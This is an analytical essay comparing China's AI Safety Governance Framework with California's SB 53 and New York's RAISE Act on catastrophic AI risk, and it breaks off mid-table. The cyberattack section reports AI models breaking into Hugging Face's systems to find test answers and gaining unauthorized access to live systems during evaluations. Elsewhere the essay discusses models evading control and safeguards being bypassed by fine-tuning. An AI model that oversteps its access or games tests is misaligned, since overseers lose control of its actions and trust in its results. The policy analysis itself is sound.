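# Catastrophic AI risk in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and in California's and New York's frontier AI laws

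## The documents compared and how they came about

A catastrophic AI risk is, roughly, a risk that an AI system will cause or contribute to death or damage on a very large scale. For example, someone might use a model to build a biological weapon, a model might carry out a major cyberattack, or a system's operators might lose the ability to correct or stop it. Between 2024 and 2026, public bodies in China and the United States wrote these concerns into official texts. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework) in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. California and New York each passed a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education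 Act, or RAISE Act.

The Framework is a long advisory document about AI risks in general, from biased training data to lost jobs, and a small part of it covers catastrophes. The two state acts deal mainly with catastrophe. They are also binding, and each state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks them.

### Foundation models, training compute and open weights

Both state acts apply to certain foundation models. These are general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers can adapt to many jobs. New York's act defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a range of tasks, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

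Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do. Both states set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to do that many.

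An open-weight model is one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese documents usually call this an "open-source model". Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticizes both arrangements. A single company designs a closed model's safety mechanisms, so outsiders struggle to audit the rules and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot send a repair to every copy.

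### The CAC and TC260

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. According to *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the CAC leads the writing and enforcement of AI rules, while other ministries handle matters such as industrial development and research ethics.

TC260 is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards. Some English summaries use its older name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. China's Standardization Administration formed the committee, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), but in practice the CAC has a firm hold on it. The chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, as a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026)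 shows. (SESEC is a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards work.)

TC260 has produced more than 400 national standards and is preparing over 80 more, according to SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). At that Standards Week, held in Zhuhai in the spring of 2026, the committee set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens.

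TC260 writes the Framework with other organisations. For version 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC, brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to a CAC announcement translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei alongside leading laboratories and universities. For version 3.0, TC260 convened the participants itself. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of them, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology support.

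### Where the Framework stands among Chinese rules

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* divides the existing rules into general legislation, administrative measures for particular technologies, and technical standards. The legislation covers cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and AI companies must obey it like everyone else. The administrative measures are regulations that bind the companies they cover, and the CAC usually issues them together with other departments.

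Companies must meet mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB, but may choose whether to follow recommended ones, which carry the prefix GB/T. TC260 also issues its own technical documents, which rank below both. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes these documents as preparation for a national standard, or as a stopgap where none exists yet.

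The rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) are an example of how documents of different rank relate to one another. In July 2023 the CAC and six other departments issued interim measures, which are binding but broad. TC260 followed in early 2024 with a technical document containing detailed security requirements, and in May 2024 with a draft recommended standard on the same subject. The draft kept most of the technical document's content but loosened some of it. Under the technical document, providers were to suspend service to a user who entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the draft, providers would set and publish their own limits.

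The Framework belongs to the lowest of these ranks. The CAC called version 2.0 a technical document of the committee. DataGuidance's *China* overview describes version 1.0 as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard, and the law firm Morrison Foerster places version 3.0 among the non-mandatory texts in its list of Chinese AI rules. A company does not break the law by disregarding the Framework, but it may still have reason to pay attention to it. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can assess companies against it.

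Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is meant mainly for Chinese readers, and this seems right. If it were mostly diplomacy, it would be weaker evidence of what Chinese regulators will do. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Version 1.0 had also led quickly to work on domestic standards. There is some evidence of a diplomatic purpose too. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to carry out the government's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it publishes an official English translation with each version. In version 3.0, the drafters name the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for joint governance.

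### Three versions of the Framework

TC260 has released every version during China's annual Cybersecurity Week: version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in Jinan. The structure has stayed largely the same:

1. principles for governing AI;
2. a classification of risks;
3. technical countermeasures;
4. governance measures, such as new rules, safety assessments and international cooperation;
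5. safety guidelines for those who develop, run and use AI.

The second and third parts correspond, so a reader can look up a risk and then find the advice for it. For instance, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. The matching countermeasure is to consider supply chain security when choosing those items and to track and repair their flaws. The duties in California's and New York's laws include nothing comparable, and this example gives an idea of how much the Framework covers besides catastrophe.

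Version 1.0 divided risks into two classes, inherent and application. (TC260's own English text has only these two, although Geopolitechs reports three.) Inherent risks come from the technology's models and algorithms, data and supporting systems. Application risks come from how people use the technology, and version 1.0 sorted them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The closing guidelines addressed developers, service providers, users in key areas and the general public in turn.

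In version 2.0, TC260 added a third class of risks, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. It also introduced risk grading, which sorts AI risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* treats these two additions as the most significant changes, and notes that the guidelines now followed the life cycle of an AI system instead of addressing one group after another. Version 2.0 also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and a supporting appendix on trustworthy AI. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that the drafters said they revised the text so soon because progress had exceeded their expectations, above all in models that reason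 step by step and in small, efficient open models that almost anyone could deploy. Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models.

Version 3.0 is mainly a response to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, whereas earlier systems only answered questions. Agents now have their own heading among the application risks, as does embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act on the physical world. A new appendix on managing the risks of agents is the longest of the three; the others cover risk grading and trustworthy AI. In the preface, the drafters point to automated cyberattacks, digital failures that spread into the physical world, and early signs of AI systems that improve themselves. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen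 Yuheng describes the change as a structural shift in governance, because what an agent does online now has effects offline. Morrison Foerster, by contrast, writes in its summary that version 3.0 continues the basic approach of version 2.0. Both descriptions are fair, since TC260 added the new material on agents to a structure it hardly changed.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's act grew out of SB 1047, a more demanding bill that State Senator Scott Wiener took through the legislature in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. According to *California's SB 53*, a guide to the act from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to put safety and cybersecurity measures in place before training began, and to undergo a yearly audit by independent assessors. Penalties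 could have reached 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence of where the technology is heading. He convened a working group to provide that evidence, led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and released the final version, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. The final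 report states that the evidence on weapons risks and on loss of control had grown since the draft.

They recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify", in which developers keep running their own safety work but disclose enough of it for outsiders to check. They did not endorse a particular bill.

Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to include the working group's idea. His press release that day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced that the largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents. Wiener argued that this only wrote into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised voluntarily. The timing was favourable,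 because on 1 July the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

The July version of the bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, but the final act sends them to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Earlier drafts would also have let the attorney general update definitions such as "frontier model". Under the final act, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them. Lawmakers did not restore the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits or the duties before training. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

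### New York: the RAISE Act and its amendment

SB 1047 was also the model for the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. New York makes such changes through a chapter amendment, a second bill that revises a law the governor has just signed. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

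The amendment brought New York's law much closer to California's. It adopted California's thresholds and much of its wording, including the requirement that large developers publish a frontier AI framework, a document stating how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. But New York gives developers less time to report an incident, and it is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

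Many summaries of the RAISE Act describe the text that the amendment replaced, so readers should check their dates. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two states was accurate when it was written, but the bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision. It lists a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a test of company size based on spending on compute, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final act measures size by revenue and caps the penalties at $1 million and $3 million, and Wiley Rein's account of the duties in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* includes no such ban. The final act keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

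## What each text counts as a catastrophic risk

California and New York now define catastrophic risk in the same words. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the official text of SB 53, it means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 operations) will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses and damage of more than $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

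- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, with no meaningful human supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Most of the duties in the two acts depend on this definition. If a harm falls outside it, a large developer does not have to discuss that harm in its frontier AI framework, though other laws may cover it. Neither act, however, prohibits a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

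### California's definition, clause by clause

The definition concerns a risk, so a company has to apply it before anything has gone wrong. The legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it set no probability threshold. Two companies could differ on whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a biological attack is material. The developer makes that judgement first, and the attorney general may later disagree.

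The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the other three activities can involve unreleased models. A dangerous model kept on a company's own servers can therefore still pose a catastrophic risk, for instance if thieves could copy its weights.

The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only or main cause. For example, a model might materially contribute to a biological attack by solving a laboratory problem the attackers could not solve, even if they chose the target and released the pathogen themselves.

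Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would be large enough. Summaries often omit the injuries. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill became law, describes the threshold in its synopsis as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Exactly 50 casualties or exactly $1 billion in damage would not be enough.

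Property can be tangible or intangible, so it should include stolen digital currency as well as wrecked buildings. A separate section of the act excludes losses in the value of equity. If a model's failure led investors to sell a company's shares and its market value fell by $5 billion, that loss would not count.

The act does not define "incident". An epidemic that began with one release would presumably be a single incident, even if it lasted for months. It is less clear whether an agent that drains ten thousand bank accounts over a weekend causes one incident or many. Harm that builds up from many unrelated uses of a model is clearly outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

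The list of three routes narrows the definition further. Suppose a frontier model running a railway's signals makes an error that causes a crash and kills 200 passengers, four times the threshold. The risk of such a crash would probably not be a catastrophic risk under the act, because a signalling error is neither murder nor assault and the model has not evaded anyone's control.

Finally, the definition has three exclusions. One covers information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can cite a virology textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. This exclusion could be difficult to apply. For example, a model might combine steps from fifty published papers into a working protocol that was not itself public. I expect developers and regulators to disagree about whether the papers contain the protocol in a similar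 enough form.

The other two exclusions are for lawful activity of the federal government and for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The software exclusion adds little, because the main clause already requires a material contribution. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity to address opponents' concerns. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

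The figures may stay as they are for some time. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so lawmakers would have to revisit "catastrophic risk" on their own initiative. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of the act in its annual report, due from 2028.

### New York's "critical harm" and the definition that replaced it

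The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used a different test from California's, called "critical harm". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the amending bill, repealed that version and adopted California's definition and its exclusions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also treats the two states' definitions as the same.

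| | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 people | 100 or more people |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property |
| Single incident | Required | Not required |
| Link to the developer | Materially contributes | Caused or materially enabled |
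| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon |
| Unsupervised conduct | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Evading control | A separate route | Not a separate route |
| Public information, lawful federal activity, loss of equity value | Excluded | No express exclusion |

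The amendment weakened other parts of New York's act, but its effect on the definition was mixed. It roughly halved the casualty threshold, added evasion of control, and removed a rule that had protected developers when somebody else did the harm. Under the original text, harm done by a terrorist using a model would count as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the terrorist's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

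On the other hand, the original list of crimes was much longer. The railway crash might have qualified as critical harm if the same conduct by a human signaller would have been criminally reckless. The original text also had no single-incident condition, so one could argue that losses from several connected events should be added together.

The old definition also had greater consequences, because the original act banned deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company whose model was close to that threshold might have had to withhold a product. The amended act instead requires the company to assess the risk and explain publicly how it manages that risk.

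### How the Framework grades risks

TC260 classifies risks by their source and then grades them by seriousness, rather than starting from a disaster of a given size. In the main text of version 3.0, under the principle on risk-oriented governance, TC260 calls for grading by use, level of intelligence and scale, and for countermeasures that match the grade.

Use is the setting in which people rely on a system. One customer might use a model to draft advertisements, while another uses the same model to help run a power station. Level of intelligence is what the system can do, so a system that plans and acts for hours would rank above one that suggests the next word. Scale is how widely people have adopted the system, for example in one clinic or in a thousand hospitals. Because use and scale depend on how people employ a model, a single model can presumably have several grades at once.

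SESEC lists the five levels in version 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems. SESEC also reports that TC260 was inviting experts to help write a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. Such a standard would matter to companies because the principle in the main text of version 3.0 is very general. It gives no number of deaths or sum of money, and it does not explain how to weigh the three factors against one another, such as whether a highly capable system with few users should rank above a simple one with a hundred million. The criteria for each level are in the Framework's appendix on grading.

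The main text of China's AI Safety Governance Framework does not connect "extremely serious" with "catastrophic". The principle on grading does not use the word "catastrophic", which appears a little earlier, in the paragraph that introduces all the principles. There, the Framework calls for active study of consensus principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but it does not define those risks or give examples.

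The call for study suggests that the drafters think there are still no agreed principles. They probably mean international agreement, since the principles on cooperation and on preventing loss of control both refer to building consensus between countries. If so, a Chinese definition of catastrophic risk may eventually come out of negotiations with other governments.

Version 3.0 also calls for a prompt response to risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and the survival and development of humanity. These risks range in gravity from a leaked medical record, which could violate someone's rights, to human extinction.

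The Framework covers some dangers similar to those in the two states' laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks in more depth, including the spread of knowledge about weapons and the loss of human control over advanced systems. But these are part of a very long list. Geopolitechs notes that it also includes hallucinated outputs (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes, carbon emissions and AI self-awareness.

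### Three invented cases

The following examples show the differences. In each example, the system is a frontier model from a large American developer, and the developer could have foreseen what happened.

**A pathogen release kills 60 people.** A small group uses a model to work out how to grow and spread a dangerous bacterium. The risk of this attack is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act because the attack kills more than 50 people and the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer's best defence would be that the group could have found substantially the same instructions in a library.

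Under the RAISE Act as first passed, 60 deaths alone would not have met the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. But an attack that killed 60 people would probably leave many others severely ill, and 40 serious injuries would have been enough to reach it. The developer could also have argued that the attackers' conduct was not a probable consequence of releasing the model.

Version 2.0 of the Framework warns that extremists might obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems. This warning would apply to an attack even if it killed nobody, though the number of victims might influence how officials responded.

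**An autonomous agent steals $900 million.** A company gives an agent access to its payment systems, and the agent transfers the money to outside accounts without human supervision. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both cover unsupervised theft by an AI, but this loss is $100 million below their $1 billion threshold. The risk of such a theft is therefore not a catastrophic risk unless the same incident causes enough other property damage to bring the total above $1 billion. A fall in the victim's share price would not count toward that total.

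The case would also have failed under the original RAISE Act, which required at least $1 billion. But the result might have changed if the same agent had stolen another $200 million from a different company a week later. The original act had no single-incident condition, so a prosecutor could have argued for adding the two thefts together. Under the current definition, that argument would depend on whether the thefts were one incident.

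TC260 treats this as a typical risk of agents. In version 3.0, it warns that an agent with excessive permissions or hijacked credentials may carry out sensitive operations without authorization. An agent that controls large payments would presumably receive a high grade for its use and its level of intelligence. Its grade for scale is less obvious, because only one company might use it.

**AI slowly puts millions of people out of work.** Over ten years, companies replace clerks, translators and programmers with AI systems, and unemployment rises to 25 percent. No version of either state act covers this, because there is no single incident, weapon or crime, and the models do what their owners want. Lost wages are also hard to describe as damage to property. The original RAISE Act's phrase "rights in money" might have fit them a little better, but the case would still have needed a weapon or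 a crime.

The Framework covers unemployment, but this does not mean that TC260 considers mass unemployment a catastrophe. SESEC lists job replacement among the derivative risks in version 2.0, and in version 3.0 TC260 still includes effects on the structure of society in that class. Grading also seems poorly suited to the problem because it rates particular applications by use, intelligence and scale, while the unemployment in this example comes from thousands of applications, each of which might deserve a low grade.

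### Whether to set a number

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that it lets companies know in advance what the law requires. A large developer in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to publish a compliant document, so it needs to know which risks the document must address. Similarly, the California Legislature told the Department of Technology to aim for definitions of covered models and developers that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. A casualty figure meets both criteria, at least after the event.

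A numerical threshold also limits official discretion. Without one, a regulator could label a minor but embarrassing accident a catastrophe after the fact. A high threshold keeps developers focused on rare disasters. If they had to assess every harm in the Framework, from biased answers to carbon emissions, they might assess biological weapons less carefully.

Critics can reply that the precision is false, because nobody can predict whether a future attack would kill 45 people or 55. That may not matter much for weapons. An attack that might kill 45 people could easily kill more, so a developer that worries about pathogens will run the same tests either way. The objection is stronger for financial harm, because a company can design a system to limit the possible loss. If a developer limited an agent to $900 million in transfers, it could argue that theft by that agent posed no catastrophic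 risk.

The figures are also somewhat arbitrary. New York lowered its threshold from 100 casualties to more than 50 in less than a year, and the amending bill's findings do not explain the change. California's findings do not explain its figures either. Neither act adjusts its $1 billion threshold for inflation, so it will fall in real terms as prices rise.

Another common worry, that many smaller harms would go uncounted, is an objection to the single-incident condition rather than to the dollar threshold. A thousand separate thefts of $5 million would cost $5 billion, but each would fall far below the threshold. A legislature can set a dollar threshold without that condition, as in the original RAISE Act.

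A numerical threshold seems reasonable in a law with penalties and less necessary in an advisory document. But without one in the grading principle, it would be hard to prove a company wrong if it gave its own product a low grade. Thresholds also only partly determine what counts as catastrophic. If California reduced its thresholds to one death and one dollar, the $900 million theft would become a catastrophic risk, but the railway crash and mass unemployment would still be outside the definition. To include them, lawmakers would have to change the list of routes, and for unemployment they would also have to drop the single-incident condition.

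## Weapons and cyberattack

TC260 and the two state legislatures all address AI that could help someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, but they differ over what kind of help matters and what a developer should do about it. They differ more on cyberattacks. TC260 is concerned about anyone who uses AI to attack computer systems, while the states' definition of catastrophic risk covers only attacks a model carries out without human supervision.

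### Which weapons each text names

Version 1.0 of the Framework covered weapons under the heading "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. A fermenter, for example, can grow cultures for a vaccine or a weapon. TC260 worried about AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to design, synthesize, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Version 2.0 described the danger as losing control of knowledge about the same four kinds of weapon.

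Version 3.0 puts more emphasis on cyberattack than on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. TC260 raises cyberattack in the preface, but mentions none of these weapons in either the preface or the principles. The opening pages of version 1.0 did not mention them either, so the omission is weak evidence that TC260 changed its mind about weapons. Chinese officials had not lost interest in the subject. Four days before TC260 released version 3.0, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to biological risks from AI. The Framework also covers a broader range of weapons risks than some other official Chinese texts. According to an earlier issue of *AI Safety in China*, the government's arms control white paper discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but no other AI-driven weapons risks.

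TC260 named missiles in both earlier versions of its framework, but the state laws do not. The state laws do name radiological weapons, or dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. TC260 did not list these, but the omission probably matters little, because its countermeasures gave the listed weapons only as examples of high-risk fields.

The states' list of weapons is closed, so leaving a weapon off it has more effect. Suppose a group uses a frontier model to design a guided missile with an ordinary explosive warhead and kills 60 people with it. The risk of that attack would not be a catastrophic risk under either act, because the missile is not a listed weapon and people, rather than the model, fired it. If the warhead contained nerve agent, the model's help with the missile might count as help in releasing a chemical weapon.

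*报告称有人试图用美AI制造致命病原体 犯罪分子与科学家的尝试被阻止* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 中华网, summarizes a report by Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. According to the report, criminals, state-backed groups, spyware vendors and scientists tried to use Anthropic's models to design missiles and bombs and to make deadly pathogens. Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate or malicious. Only the pathogen projects clearly involve a weapon listed in California's and New York's laws.

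The state acts cover help in the "creation or release" of a weapon, while version 1.0 of China's framework also covered acquiring one. Advice on stealing a finished warhead from a depot would help someone acquire a weapon, but it is hard to call that help in creating or releasing one.

### What "expert-level assistance" means

The state acts do not define "expert-level assistance". On a natural reading, it means help with the work itself, about as good as a specialist would give.

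If someone asks a model which bacteria armies have studied as weapons, the answer is information found in any encyclopedia. If the same person explains that a culture keeps dying and uploads photographs, and the model identifies the fault in the procedure and suggests a fix, it is giving the kind of help an experienced microbiologist would give at the bench. The exclusion for publicly accessible information supports this distinction, because it removes facts that a person could have found without AI.

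TC260's wording in version 1.0 suggests a different test. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, whereas lower requirements for non-experts are an effect on the person who receives it. A model could lower the requirements for a beginner by teaching basic laboratory technique, but that might not be expert-level assistance. A model that solves a hard problem for a professional virologist gives expert-level assistance even though no non-expert is involved.

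The difference affects how a developer would test a model. A developer applying the state acts' wording could ask specialists to grade the model's answers to difficult weapons questions. It would do better under TC260's wording to compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only a search engine. A careful company would probably do both, since a model can score well with specialists and still confuse beginners.

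The states' phrase resembles language companies already use. One developer's *safety security framework* lists four categories of risk, including "expert-level guidance" that could enable dangerous CBRN weapons.

### Excluding data and setting thresholds

TC260's most specific advice on weapons concerns training data. In version 1.0 of its framework, it told developers to screen this data strictly to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. To prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction, it also recommended removing features that people might abuse and improving the ability to trace how customers use a system.

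California and New York let developers decide what to leave out. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how they apply mitigations based on the results. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer commits to act. For example, a company might decide that if its model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will block such requests and check the identity of laboratory customers. The company chooses both the threshold and the response, then publishes them.

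Many companies had such policies before the law required them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their shared components include capability thresholds, security for model weights, restrictions on dangerous uses, and conditions under which a company would halt deployment. Google calls some of the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* "Critical Capability Levels."

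TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) contained a similar but much vaguer proposal. It called for registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities "have reached a certain threshold" and requiring them to have safety protections throughout their life cycle. It gave no figure for the threshold and did not link it to weapons.

Each remedy could help correct a weakness in the other. Without a capability test, a developer that removes weapons data may never find out whether the removal worked, because a model can learn dangerous skills from harmless material. A developer that sets its own threshold can set it too high, or respond to a worrying result with a weak mitigation. Specific advice such as TC260's at least gives outsiders something definite to ask about. Neither state act stops a company from filtering its data, testing the model, and naming both steps in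 its frontier AI framework.

### What data exclusion can and cannot do

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge is still in the weights, and a clever prompt or a little further training can often bring it out. Excluding dangerous material from the training data leaves less for an attacker to recover. This precaution is also one of the few that remain in an open-weight model after release. A company can monitor the users of its own service and close their accounts, but it cannot do this when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

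The first difficulty is deciding what to remove from the training data. A paper on how a virus infects lung cells is useful to vaccine researchers and possibly to an attacker. A narrow filter would leave such papers in, and a capable model might work out much of the removed material from them, but a broader filter would make the model worse at ordinary biology and medicine.

Excluding material from training data also does little against retrieval, in which a system looks up documents while answering and adds them to its input. A model that has never seen a protocol can read it in seconds if a user uploads it or a search tool finds it. The model's skill in understanding and applying the text comes from general training. A developer can limit the search tool in its own service but cannot stop someone else from connecting a downloaded copy of the model to a library of weapons papers.

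Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is a more lasting way around the remedy. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, warns that others can use fine-tuning to bypass an open-weight model's safeguards. Restoring missing knowledge should be harder than training a model to stop refusing requests, because the attacker has to find the missing documents, prepare them and pay for more training. But a well-funded group could do this and then share the result.

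Data exclusion therefore probably works best against people with little skill or money. A state weapons programme would have less trouble replacing the data. TC260 had such non-experts in mind in version 1.0, and Chinese researchers remain concerned about similar groups. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report, examines how terrorist organizations and international criminal groups might misuse advanced AI.

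### Cyberattack in the Framework

TC260 has written about AI and hacking since version 1.0 of its framework, which listed uses such as finding software flaws, cracking passwords and sending phishing emails. It also mentioned cyber weapons in the same item as nuclear and biological ones. Its cyberspace countermeasures barely addressed these threats. They advised developers to protect models from tampering and to keep personal and other important data safe in a model's output, which would not hinder a criminal using an intact model to write malicious code. The more general advice to remove features that people might abuse was more relevant.

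Version 3.0 lists three risks under a separate heading for AI's impact on cybersecurity. The first is the spread of attack capability. An attacker can now instruct an AI system in ordinary language to carry out a complex attack. TC260 adds that attackers may build and distribute cyber weapons that operate by themselves.

Cyber defence may also lag behind attack. Many security products recognize an attack by comparing it with fixed rules or samples of earlier attacks. TC260 warns that this approach may fail structurally against AI systems that change tactics as they go. It also expects uneven progress in AI to upset the balance of security in cyberspace, presumably because some countries and companies will have much better tools than others.

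There is some evidence that defenders are struggling, although not always for the reason TC260 gives. 吴 (2026), in the Xinhua analysis *新闻分析｜AI对网络安全的“双刃剑”效应日益凸显*, reports that recent updates to Apple's operating systems contained about five times as many security fixes as earlier ones, and that AI tools had helped to find several of the flaws. But Apple received so many false AI-generated reports that it limited how many each researcher could submit. Because of the limit, an Italian company that had found more than 50 flaws in three weeks could not report them. Apple had too few people to check the reports, and better attack detection would not have helped.

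The remaining risk is that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form an intention to attack on its own and carry the attack out. TC260 says that in serious cases this could cause a widespread incident without warning. It explains in a separate box that developers give agents network access and the ability to run programs and change files. If the limits on an agent's behaviour, its isolation from other systems and its monitoring are all inadequate, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations.

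Such attacks have already happened, most prominently when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. 吴 also reports that Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had gained unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations.

### Cyberattack in the state acts

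California's lawmakers were also thinking about misuse by people, since the act's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" next to biological attacks as an example of catastrophic risk. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower, because it covers cyberattacks only when there is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a condition it doesn't apply to help with weapons. The act defines neither "cyberattack" nor "meaningful".

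The table compares the result with version 3.0 of the Framework, assuming the harm in each case is large enough to meet the states' thresholds.

| Case | Framework 3.0 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
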